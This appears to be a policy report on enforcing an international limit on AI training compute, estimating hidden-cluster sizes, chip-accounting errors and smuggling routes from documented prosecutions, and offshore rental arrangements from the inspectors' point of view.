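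The choice depends largely on what the parties fear. A government worried that a rival will gain a decisive military or economic lead can reasonably judge a hidden cluster by how its compute compares with that of other projects. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. A hidden run of 10^27 FLOP would be 200 times smaller. This comparison is less useful to a government worried about losing control of an AI system, because one such system anywhere would be enough to cause the harm it fears.

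The type of agreement also matters because the performance effect assumes that the owners of declared chips keep training larger models, which they would not do under a ban. If every party obeyed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the declared chips would mostly be running existing models, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit every month. The other parties could still respond with their declared chips, since a million H100s could in principle match a 10^25 FLOP run in about seven hours. But they would first have to discover the hidden run, and they would have to be willing to abandon the limit themselves.

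The absolute view is weak because, as MIRI acknowledges, nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous. If training methods and data stay the same, researchers can predict fairly well how much a larger run will improve a model's predictions of text, but not which dangerous abilities the improvement will bring. MIRI describes its limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the methods that exist when an agreement begins. Another commenter argued that the choice of limit should give more weight to enforcement. If 10^20 FLOP were enough, which the commenter thought possible, a few dozen H100s could do the training in about an hour, and no inspectorate could prevent it. MIRI's caution is a good reason to set a low legal limit, but small clusters would still be hard to find. A search planner needs to know both the smallest cluster that might be dangerous and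 the smallest that inspectors can realistically detect, and has to tell governments when the second is larger.

### Why the target shrinks

Whatever size negotiators choose will go out of date, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 10^24 in two years. A single invention can also cut the requirement suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

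Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit and lower it when a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less computation than earlier models needed. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limit immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. Both procedures keep the law up to date, but each time the limit is lowered, inspectors have to look for smaller clusters. For this reason, Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into better training methods, a much more intrusive measure than counting chips.

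Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI tracks individual data centers through satellite images, cooling equipment and regulatory filings. In *Google Omaha*, it estimates that a Google site in Nebraska had 40,000 H100-equivalents on 79 megawatts in April 2024, or about 500 per megawatt. In September 2026 the site had an estimated 199,000 on 237 megawatts, or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. Over the whole period, computing power per megawatt rises by about 40 percent a year, the same rate that Berg and Ho assume for new hardware.

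The site average understates the efficiency of the newest equipment because it includes older buildings that are still in use. The two buildings that Epoch AI expects in 2028 would add 705,000 H100-equivalents on 158 megawatts. At that ratio, a cluster equal to 10,000 H100s would draw a little over 2 megawatts instead of 10. The projection could be wrong, since neither building was under construction in May 2026 and the choice of chips is partly a guess. Google also designs most of these chips for its own use, and a violator who depends on smuggled or older chips would not get the same power savings.

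A more efficient chip reduces the electricity and floor space a cluster needs but not the number of H100-equivalents missing from the accounts, while a better algorithm reduces all three. A cluster needs 2,900 H100s and about 3 megawatts to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after two years about 320 H100-equivalents could produce a model of the same ability. If chips also became 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, they would draw about 160 kilowatts. This estimate is pessimistic for the searchers because a secret project may not keep up with the best methods, but MIRI thinks recent algorithmic progress has been much faster than threefold a year.

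### Less compute for work on existing models

The calculations so far assume that a violator trains a model from scratch. A violator who already has a strong model can improve it considerably with fewer chips through post-training, as developers routinely do. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favors the successful attempts.

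The MIRI draft separately bans post-training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its main limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, so a treaty cannot take them back, but it can try to stop people from making large improvements to them. A hundred H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP in about a month. Sixteen, which the draft would leave unmonitored, would take between two and a half and six months, depending on the assumed speed. The 16-chip rule therefore protects much less against forbidden post-training than against forbidden training from scratch, which would take the same chips at least two years.

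Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek give a rough idea of how much compute reinforcement learning can require. Scher and colleagues estimate that V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and that R1, which DeepSeek made from V3 mainly through reinforcement learning, took about 4 × 10^24 in total. The difference suggests that the later stage took around 10^24 FLOP, although both figures are rounded. A thousand H100s could do that in a month. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at tasks, which separate machines can do with little communication, so a violator has less need to put the chips in one building.

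With distillation, a limit can count computation that a hidden cluster never performed. Aguirre adds the training of the larger model to the total for any model that learns from its outputs. A small model distilled from a 10^27 FLOP system would therefore break his limit even if it was trained on only a few hundred chips. This rule closes a legal loophole but does not help inspectors find the cluster, which would look like any other of its size.

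Inference, which means running a finished model, has no useful minimum cluster size. Scher and Thiergart note that a personal laptop can already run small models. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a large model of about 600 billion parameters at one byte each. A shipping container with 100 H100s could hold a dozen copies of such a model, and 10,000 H100s could hold more than a thousand, each able to work on many tasks at once. If an existing model is already dangerous, the search target depends on how many copies governments can tolerate, not on the training limit. Scher and colleagues accept that controls would then have to cover inference as well, but their draft mainly tries to prevent such a model from being trained. Aguirre proposes an inference limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, but that is the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s, so a hidden cluster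 of 10,000 could run more than a thousand copies without reaching it.

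## Counting chips to find out how many are missing

Once inspectors have settled how large a cluster they must find, they can ask whether enough AI chips are missing to build it. They do this with a chip balance, which starts from everything the factories have made:

unaccounted for = chips produced − chips located − chips retired

If the remainder for a country is 5,000 chips, no hidden cluster there can hold more than 5,000, however well it is disguised. Satellite images and power records cannot set such a limit, because a skilled violator may leave little evidence in either. But the result is only as accurate as the three inputs, and nobody outside the industry can yet measure any of them precisely.

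### Filling in the three terms

Production is the easiest term to estimate because few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the arithmetic. TSMC also dominates CoWoS, the packaging step that mounts logic and memory together. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic. Each model of chip uses a known amount of all three, so an auditor with access to the factories could compare the counts. A company that reported 100,000 chips after buying memory for 150,000 would have to explain the difference.

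Outsiders have to estimate chip counts from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data estimates Nvidia's output by dividing its revenue from each chip model by the average price. Analysts put 2024 revenue from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, at just over $12 billion, which at $12,000 each means about a million chips. Epoch AI allows for prices between $10,000 and $15,000, so the same revenue could represent 800,000 to 1.2 million chips.

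To locate chips, Scher and Thiergart propose a registry. Operators report which chips they hold and where, update the entry when chips change hands, and let inspectors check that a random sample is present. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, a sample of n finds at least one gap with probability:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a state lists a million chips but has moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. Checking 300 serial numbers, drawn at random from the whole list, would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the missing chips. The check fails if operators can move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, so Scher and Thiergart also want cameras and controlled perimeters.

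Retired chips are harder to verify. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract them, on the grounds that the stock is growing so fast that retirements barely change the total. That is reasonable for measuring the world's computing power but not for finding a few thousand missing chips. Chips in storage can also appear to be missing if the count leaves them out. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data, Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and the American cloud company CoreWeave had an estimated 79,000 chips in hand for data center capacity due in early 2026.

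### What the public figures add up to

Koopmanschap and Barten ran a rough version of the balance on Epoch AI's data. They found that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips had been traced to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million were held by others.

Although the unit is called chips, it must be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at about 25 percent of the world total, which makes the total about 20 million. The Chinese figure also supports this reading, because Huawei alone shipped an estimated 1.25 million physical chips in 2024 and 2025, more than the whole figure. Epoch AI converts chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to the H100, which makes Huawei's chips equal to about 710,000 H100-equivalents. Adding roughly 400,000 for the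 Nvidia chips that Chinese customers bought officially gives 1.11 million.

Inspectors need to know both the computing power of the missing chips, measured in H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips they have to find. China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents are well over two million chips.

The traced chips appear to belong to seven American companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71 percent of the total to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and adding CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI brings the sum to almost exactly 15.7 million.

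| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |

"Everyone else" covers dozens of smaller cloud companies, national computing projects and firms such as Tesla. It also seems to include the chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI now lists separately at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

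Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities Epoch AI has mapped hold 15 percent of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI mapped only large, visible sites, and its *AI Chip Owners* does not cover which country a company's chips are in. Under an agreement, Google could presumably supply an address for each of its chips within weeks, but it would be harder to locate the chips of owners who do not want to disclose them.

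Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million, which they treat as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. This is a guess about tracing that nobody has yet done, and it assumes that chips with a known owner are not hidden. A government worried about China would instead add the smuggled chips to the 1.12 million, for a total of 1.4 to 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and nobody is obliged to show inspectors where those chips are. Even 1.4 million is almost five times what a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days requires. Most of these chips are surely doing ordinary commercial work, but a chip balance cannot confirm that.

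The figures also stop at the end of 2025. Chip makers sold more than half of the 20 million in that year, so if sales merely held steady in 2026, the stock would be around 30 million by the end of 2026.

### How a small error hides a large cluster

One percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, enough for about 70 clusters of 2,900, each able to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

The public estimates are much less accurate than that. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for sales of particular chips span about a factor of two. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, the interval runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap larger than China's entire official stock. Makers that Epoch AI does not track probably account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, but that could still be up to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March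 2026 the researchers cut their estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. This correction lowered the estimated world total by about 730,000 H100-equivalents.

Nuclear accountants have the same difficulty with "material unaccounted for". They calculate the smallest loss they could detect with 95 percent probability while raising a false alarm only 5 percent of the time. With normally distributed errors, that loss is about 3.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the world chip count were one percent, the smallest loss auditors could reliably detect would be about 660,000 H100-equivalents. To detect a loss of 2,900, they would need a standard deviation of about 0.004 percent.

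A list of serial numbers could show precisely how many chips are missing, which no estimate based on revenue will ever do. Inspectors can count chips exactly, like sealed fuel rods, and most of today's uncertainty exists because outsiders cannot see the factories' records. Inspectors could also run a separate balance for each chip model and country, so that a gap of a few thousand chips would not go unnoticed in a total of millions.

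### Where chips can drop out of the count

The most serious gap is the stock of chips that already exist when an agreement begins. Inspectors can follow new chips out of the factory, but for older ones they depend on what owners declare. Unlike the plutonium that exposed North Korea's false declaration, a chip hidden before the agreement carries no evidence of its past. Sales records help only partly, because Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server assemblers and distributors. Even Nvidia has to use purchase orders and other data to estimate how much of its revenue comes from particular end customers.

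Some factories may also stay closed to inspectors. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes the AI chips that the Beijing company Cambricon designs, and Huawei has been moving away from foreign suppliers. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips range from 200,000, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 and suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

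The 2026 figures that Epoch AI has collected are production plans. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double production of its leading chip, the 910C, from about 300,000 to about 600,000. SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025, 653,000, already exceeds that target. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips, up from 127,673 in 2025.

Small discrepancies also matter. Cambricon sold 117,436 chips in 2025, about 10,000 fewer than it made. If those 10,000 were all its main AI chip, they would equal about 2,700 H100s, close to the number needed for a 10^25 FLOP training run in 100 days. They are most likely ordinary unsold stock, but an inspector would need to see them.

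Foreign suppliers' records can set an upper limit on a closed factory's output. Huawei long depended on imported memory and on logic from TSMC, so it cannot have built more chips than those parts allowed. This limit becomes less useful as Chinese firms make more of the parts themselves. A secret factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a factory infeasible for today's most advanced chips, and expect that even a simpler one would be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

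Owners can also hide chips by reporting them as broken. Chips do fail, and experts disagree about how long they last. Epoch AI suggests three to six years. If the owner of a million chips reports that 6 percent failed in a year when only 5 percent did, 10,000 working chips go uncounted. Inspectors can prevent this by matching each broken chip to its serial number and watching its destruction. There may be no evidence at all for chips that owners scrapped before an agreement. To estimate CoreWeave's stock, Epoch AI assumed that the company retired about half of its 17,000 chips from 2022 during the following year.

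### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart accept that chips are hard to count but think searching for secret data centers is harder. They expect that a determined government could split a training run across clusters of 5,000 chips and hide each site. A search of buildings would also waste effort because, by one estimate they cite, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI. It might even require access to classified government computer rooms that contain no AI chips. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the chips. They would still look for buildings as a supplement to counting chips, and they think the search could work well if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

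Epoch AI's correction for Trainium2 offers a little support for this view, though it is only one case. Epoch had inferred its original estimate of 2.5 million chips from Amazon's data centers, using satellite data and company statements. A Morgan Stanley forecast based on TSMC's packaging capacity had put 2025 production at 1.1 million. Together with the roughly 300,000 from 2024, that matches the 1.4 million Amazon later reported.

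The main objection is that tracking cannot cover chips that buyers have already dispersed. Scher and Thiergart concede that millions of chips exist with no central record. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement controlled all new chips, inspectors would need to search for hidden capacity only at the start of the agreement. They also think this search is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as smaller clusters begin to matter.

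Unregistered chips would soon be a small share of the world's computing power because sales are growing fast, but they could still become more dangerous. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, two years from now 10,000 hidden H100s could do what 90,000 can do today. Old chips wear out, but better methods may make up for this. Each year without a registry also adds 10 million or more H100-equivalents to the stock that inspectors would have to trace later, so governments have reason to start recording sales before they agree on any limit.

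### Location checks on chips

Servers could also locate a chip remotely. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the device that answered is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. Combining measurements from several servers can narrow down the region.

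The weak point is the private key, a secret number inside the chip that proves which chip is responding. Anyone who extracts it can put a decoy computer near the server and move the real chip elsewhere. H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand attacks by the most capable governments. In November 2024 they estimated that chips with better protection were at least two years away, and that replacing much of the existing stock would take more than another year. A faster option is to seal existing chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor. They estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Installers would need physical access to every chip, so this would not work for a hidden cluster.

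A hidden cluster would not reply to a location check. The checks still help because they reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips by locating those of honest owners, and because a failure to reply is suspicious if the law requires a reply.

The technology is not yet ready for that role. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten described the chip-control methods in the literature as proposals whose details and costs were still unsettled. Nvidia announced monitoring software in December 2025 that can indicate where chips are, but customers choose whether to install it, and a violator would not install it. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips covered by US export rules. It would not apply to chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China.

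## Hidden clusters built from smuggled, older or consumer chips

A registry would cover chips that pass through a monitored supply chain. A violator could avoid it by smuggling new chips out of that chain, collecting older data center chips sold before anyone kept records, or buying gaming graphics cards.

### How many chips smugglers move

The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Purchases that evade these rules are the best evidence of how many chips can leak from a controlled supply. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the think tank IAPS, described the smuggling as limited but likely to grow.

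Chip smuggling had grown by 2024. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China that year, with a median of 140,000. The estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input. It covers shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies that act as fronts, buying large lots directly from manufacturers and sending some of them on. As a rough check, the researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They considered these data patchy, and sellers may well advertise chips they do not have.

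Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 and estimates the total in two ways. One way starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

If half of the alleged chips arrived and a quarter of all smuggling came to light, the total would be 564,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method. But nobody knows what share comes to light. Epoch AI bases its figure of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. The simplified formula gives 1.4 million chips at 10 percent and 176,000 at 80 percent.

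The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each sells in a year, then adds chips that reach buyers without a dealer. Its median estimate is 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two methods into an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 for the same two years. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Epoch AI took its dealer figures largely from CNAS and the ChinaTalk analyst started from CNAS's total for 2024.

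Customs statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price in the largest smuggling case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

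Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research nonprofit, identified 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traced six more shipments worth a total of $642,060. At $25,000 per H100, these finds together equal roughly 600 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

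### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 on the defendants' instructions. The servers went from the United States through Taiwan to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth were sent this way within a few weeks in spring 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, and assumes that at least half reached China.

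The buyer ordered more servers than it had space to store or use. Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and ordered audits. According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Chang allegedly responded by arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases for data center space, and the conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of nonworking replica servers. In August 2025, the compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

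Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummies. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026)), and Chang remains at large.

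The stickers matter for any future chip registry because an inspector who checked a random sample of serial numbers, as the chip balance requires, would have found every number in place. To catch this trick, the inspector would have to switch on the sampled servers and verify each chip's identity using its internal key.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Smugglers in a Houston case used simpler methods. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes how Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. According to the charges against an alleged accomplice, straw buyers claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN",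 and the shipping papers listed generic computer parts.

Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China, and federal agents detained some of the goods. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from this case as having reached China, although $160 million would buy more than 6,000 at $25,000 each.

Such cases have multiplied, and in November 2026 US officials counted 17 defendants in six investigations (Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). US officials are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, but have announced no charges against it.

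Both the government and Nvidia have put few resources into enforcing export controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers earned about $140 million from just three reported cases, compared with an annual export enforcement budget of $55 million. Nvidia had only about three dozen of its 42,000 employees on its trade compliance team, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

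These cases may still make smuggling look easier to detect than it would be under an agreement. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise openly and customs officers record the imports. A government that had promised not to hold undeclared chips would have reason to suppress both the advertisements and the import records. Investigators would then depend more on sellers' records and on identifying buyers who order more chips than they can house.

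### What smuggled chips can do

A smuggled H100 computes as fast as a legal one. Epoch AI counts a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, as roughly 2.5 H100s. B200s made up about half of the Super Micro total.

The harder task is gathering enough chips in one place. Chinese dealers told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips, though Epoch AI lists one broker who handled 2,400 and another who handled 4,800. Nvidia carried out an on-site inspection because the order for 2,400 was so large. Larger concentrations may exist. A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party relays claims that the developer DeepSeek has several thousand banned Blackwell chips.

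### Older data center chips

Export rules usually limit how fast each chip can be, not how many a buyer may own. The main American measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes, and the main limit is 4,800. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is just above it at 312 × 16 = 4,992, while the V100, from 2017, scores 2,000. Nvidia also designed newer chips, such as the L20, to stay below the limits. An agreement that defined AI chips by speed would have the same gap, because a violator could make up for slower chips by using more of them.

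Many A100s were not covered by the export rules because their owners bought them before the rules took effect. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 by mid-2022, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 A100s could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 93 days.

Cloud companies sell other chips when they replace them. Chips are often resold in small lots, and each resale moves them further from the manufacturer's records. Epoch AI counts just 400 A100s in one American case. Its estimates imply that smugglers took about 29,000 A100s to China in 2024, while CNAS's imply about 45,000.

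An A100 does a little under a third of an H100's work but uses well over half as much electricity. Matching a cluster of H100s with A100s also takes about three times as many servers, cables and network switches, and the A100 cluster spends more of its time passing results between servers. The extra power use and equipment give inspectors more to notice, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that older chips lack built-in security features that could help verify their use.

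### Gaming cards

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. It also has less memory, at 24 gigabytes. If training a model with 400 billion parameters needs 12 bytes for each, the total of 4.8 terabytes fits in the memory of 60 H100s but takes 200 RTX 4090s. H100s in the same server can send one another about 450 gigabytes per second. The RTX 4090 has no such link and must use the computer's ordinary internal connection, which carries about 32 gigabytes per second.

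Nvidia's license for its gaming drivers forbids data center use, though that would hardly deter a violator of an international agreement. The United States has restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China since late 2023. Its successor, the RTX 5090, was openly for sale on Chinese social media in 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

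Workshops can fix some of the RTX 4090's weaknesses. In late 2023, hardware news sites reported that Chinese workshops were taking apart thousands of the cards and moving the processors to slimmer boards that fit in servers. Later versions had 48 gigabytes of memory, which halves the number of cards needed to hold a model but does not speed up the connection between them.

Nvidia said in early 2024 that more than 100 million computers contained one of its RTX graphics cards. Most of these cards are much slower than the RTX 4090, but if one in a hundred matched it, those cards would equal about 330,000 H100s in rated performance. No registry could track every card in people's homes. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis and leave open whether such cards could be used to break an agreement. Of the eight proposals they compare, only MIRI's draft treaty includes export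 controls on chips not made for AI.

### The same run on different chips

The table shows what a violator would need to complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days. It assumes 16-bit training and 40 percent utilization, except in the last row. The H100 draws one kilowatt, about four fifths of its share of the server's maximum power rating, and the other data center chips draw the same fraction of their shares. The RTX 4090 draws 0.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server.

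| Chip | Chips needed | Eight-chip servers | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1,200 | 150 | 1.7 MW |
| H100 | 2,900 | 360 | 3 MW |
| A100 | 9,300 | 1,160 | 6 MW |
| RTX 4090, 40 percent utilization | 8,800 | 1,100 | 4 MW |
| RTX 4090, 20 percent utilization | 17,500 | 2,200 | 8 MW |

The first RTX 4090 row is almost certainly too optimistic, because it ignores the slow connections. The 20 percent in the second row is a guess, and the true figure could be lower. No developer is known to have trained a model of this size on gaming cards.

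The choice of number format also matters. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions against relying on raw speed alone. The A100, for example, handles 8-bit whole numbers but not the 8-bit floating-point format that some developers now use for training. With that format, 1,450 H100s would be enough, but a violator using A100s would still need 9,300.

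### Which source matters at which size

If an agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI proposes, a violator needs a tenth as many chips as the table lists, or 290 H100s, 930 A100s or perhaps 1,750 gaming cards. Any of these clusters would draw less than a megawatt. Any of the three sources could supply the chips, and a single ordinary order from a Chinese dealer would cover the H100s. Gaming cards matter most at this scale because a buyer could collect them without buying any monitored chips.

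For a 10^25 FLOP training run, smuggled and older chips are the main concern. One large order through a broker, or one company's stock from before export controls, would be enough. A cluster of 17,500 gaming cards is possible, but its owner would have to buy, rebuild and connect the cards, and then explain an 8-megawatt load. A violator who can get data center chips has little reason to build a gaming-card cluster.

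At 10^27 FLOP, the numbers in the table grow a hundredfold. A violator would need 930,000 A100s, or 1.75 million gaming cards drawing about 800 megawatts, so a secret cluster of either is unrealistic. Smuggled chips are still a concern because the 290,000 H100-equivalents required are 44 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled, although those chips are spread among many owners. If all the servers in the Super Micro case had gone to one operator, they could have completed such a run in about seven months.

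## Clusters rented or owned through shell companies abroad

A violator can keep a hidden cluster in another country and run training jobs on it over an ordinary internet connection, without smuggling chips into its own territory. Inspectors could then search that whole territory and not find the cluster.

### Four ways to train abroad

The simplest way to use a cluster abroad is to rent from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing time on its servers. A customer with larger needs can lease a data center or one of its halls and have an operator buy and run the servers. A violator who wants more control can own the site through shell companies, which exist only to hold property or sign contracts for someone else.

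With any of these arrangements, the violator can also send engineers to carry the training data to the site in their luggage. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives, to train a model on rented Nvidia servers.

The table shows what outsiders would normally learn from each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Host state | Landlord | Cloud provider | Chip seller | Bank |
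|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting cloud capacity | Provider's imports and power use | Provider's name and total power | Customer's account, chips and hours | Provider's name | Customer's payments |
| Leasing a data center | Tenant's name, imports and power use | Tenant's name, power and visitors | Same as above, if one runs the servers | Whoever ordered the servers | Loan papers, often naming the main tenant |
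| Owning through shells | Registered owners and directors, permits | No landlord | No provider | Shell's name and stated site | Real owner, if the bank checks |
| Sending data and staff | Visas and customs forms | Visitor logs | Uploads from local drives | Nothing | Travel costs |

Cloud providers come closest to having complete information. A provider that knows how many chips a customer used, and for how long, can calculate the largest training run the customer could have completed, without looking at the customer's data. But the account holder may be a front for someone else, and a violator who owns the site doesn't need a provider.

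### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

The best evidence on how these arrangements work comes from Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad, mostly without breaking the rules as officials then applied them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 American rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention selling such a company computing time. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported that in May 2025 BIS called supplying chips to providers that train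 models for Chinese companies a red flag, but only because of possible weapons or military intelligence uses.

Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies that trained their latest models in Singapore and Malaysia on clusters leased from non-Chinese operators. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* cites a Financial Times report that dates the move offshore to April 2025, when Washington tightened its controls on the H20 chip. ByteDance had already rented abroad before then. In January 2025, an analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* called it a top customer of Oracle and Google.

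ByteDance's largest known deal is with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company set up in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported plans for another 36,000 B200s, likely to cost more than $2.5 billion. These would provide about as much compute as 90,000 H100s, enough for a 10^25 FLOP run in just over three days or a 10^27 FLOP run in under eleven months. Nvidia said the export rules deliberately allow clouds outside controlled countries. Aolani said it followed the rules and its customers had no claim on the chips.

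The equipment also reached Aolani indirectly. According to ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*, which cites the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, a company close to the Chinese server maker Inspur bought the equipment through an entity registered in the United States. An investigator following Nvidia's sales records might therefore find an American buyer, a Malaysian site and a Cayman parent but not ByteDance.

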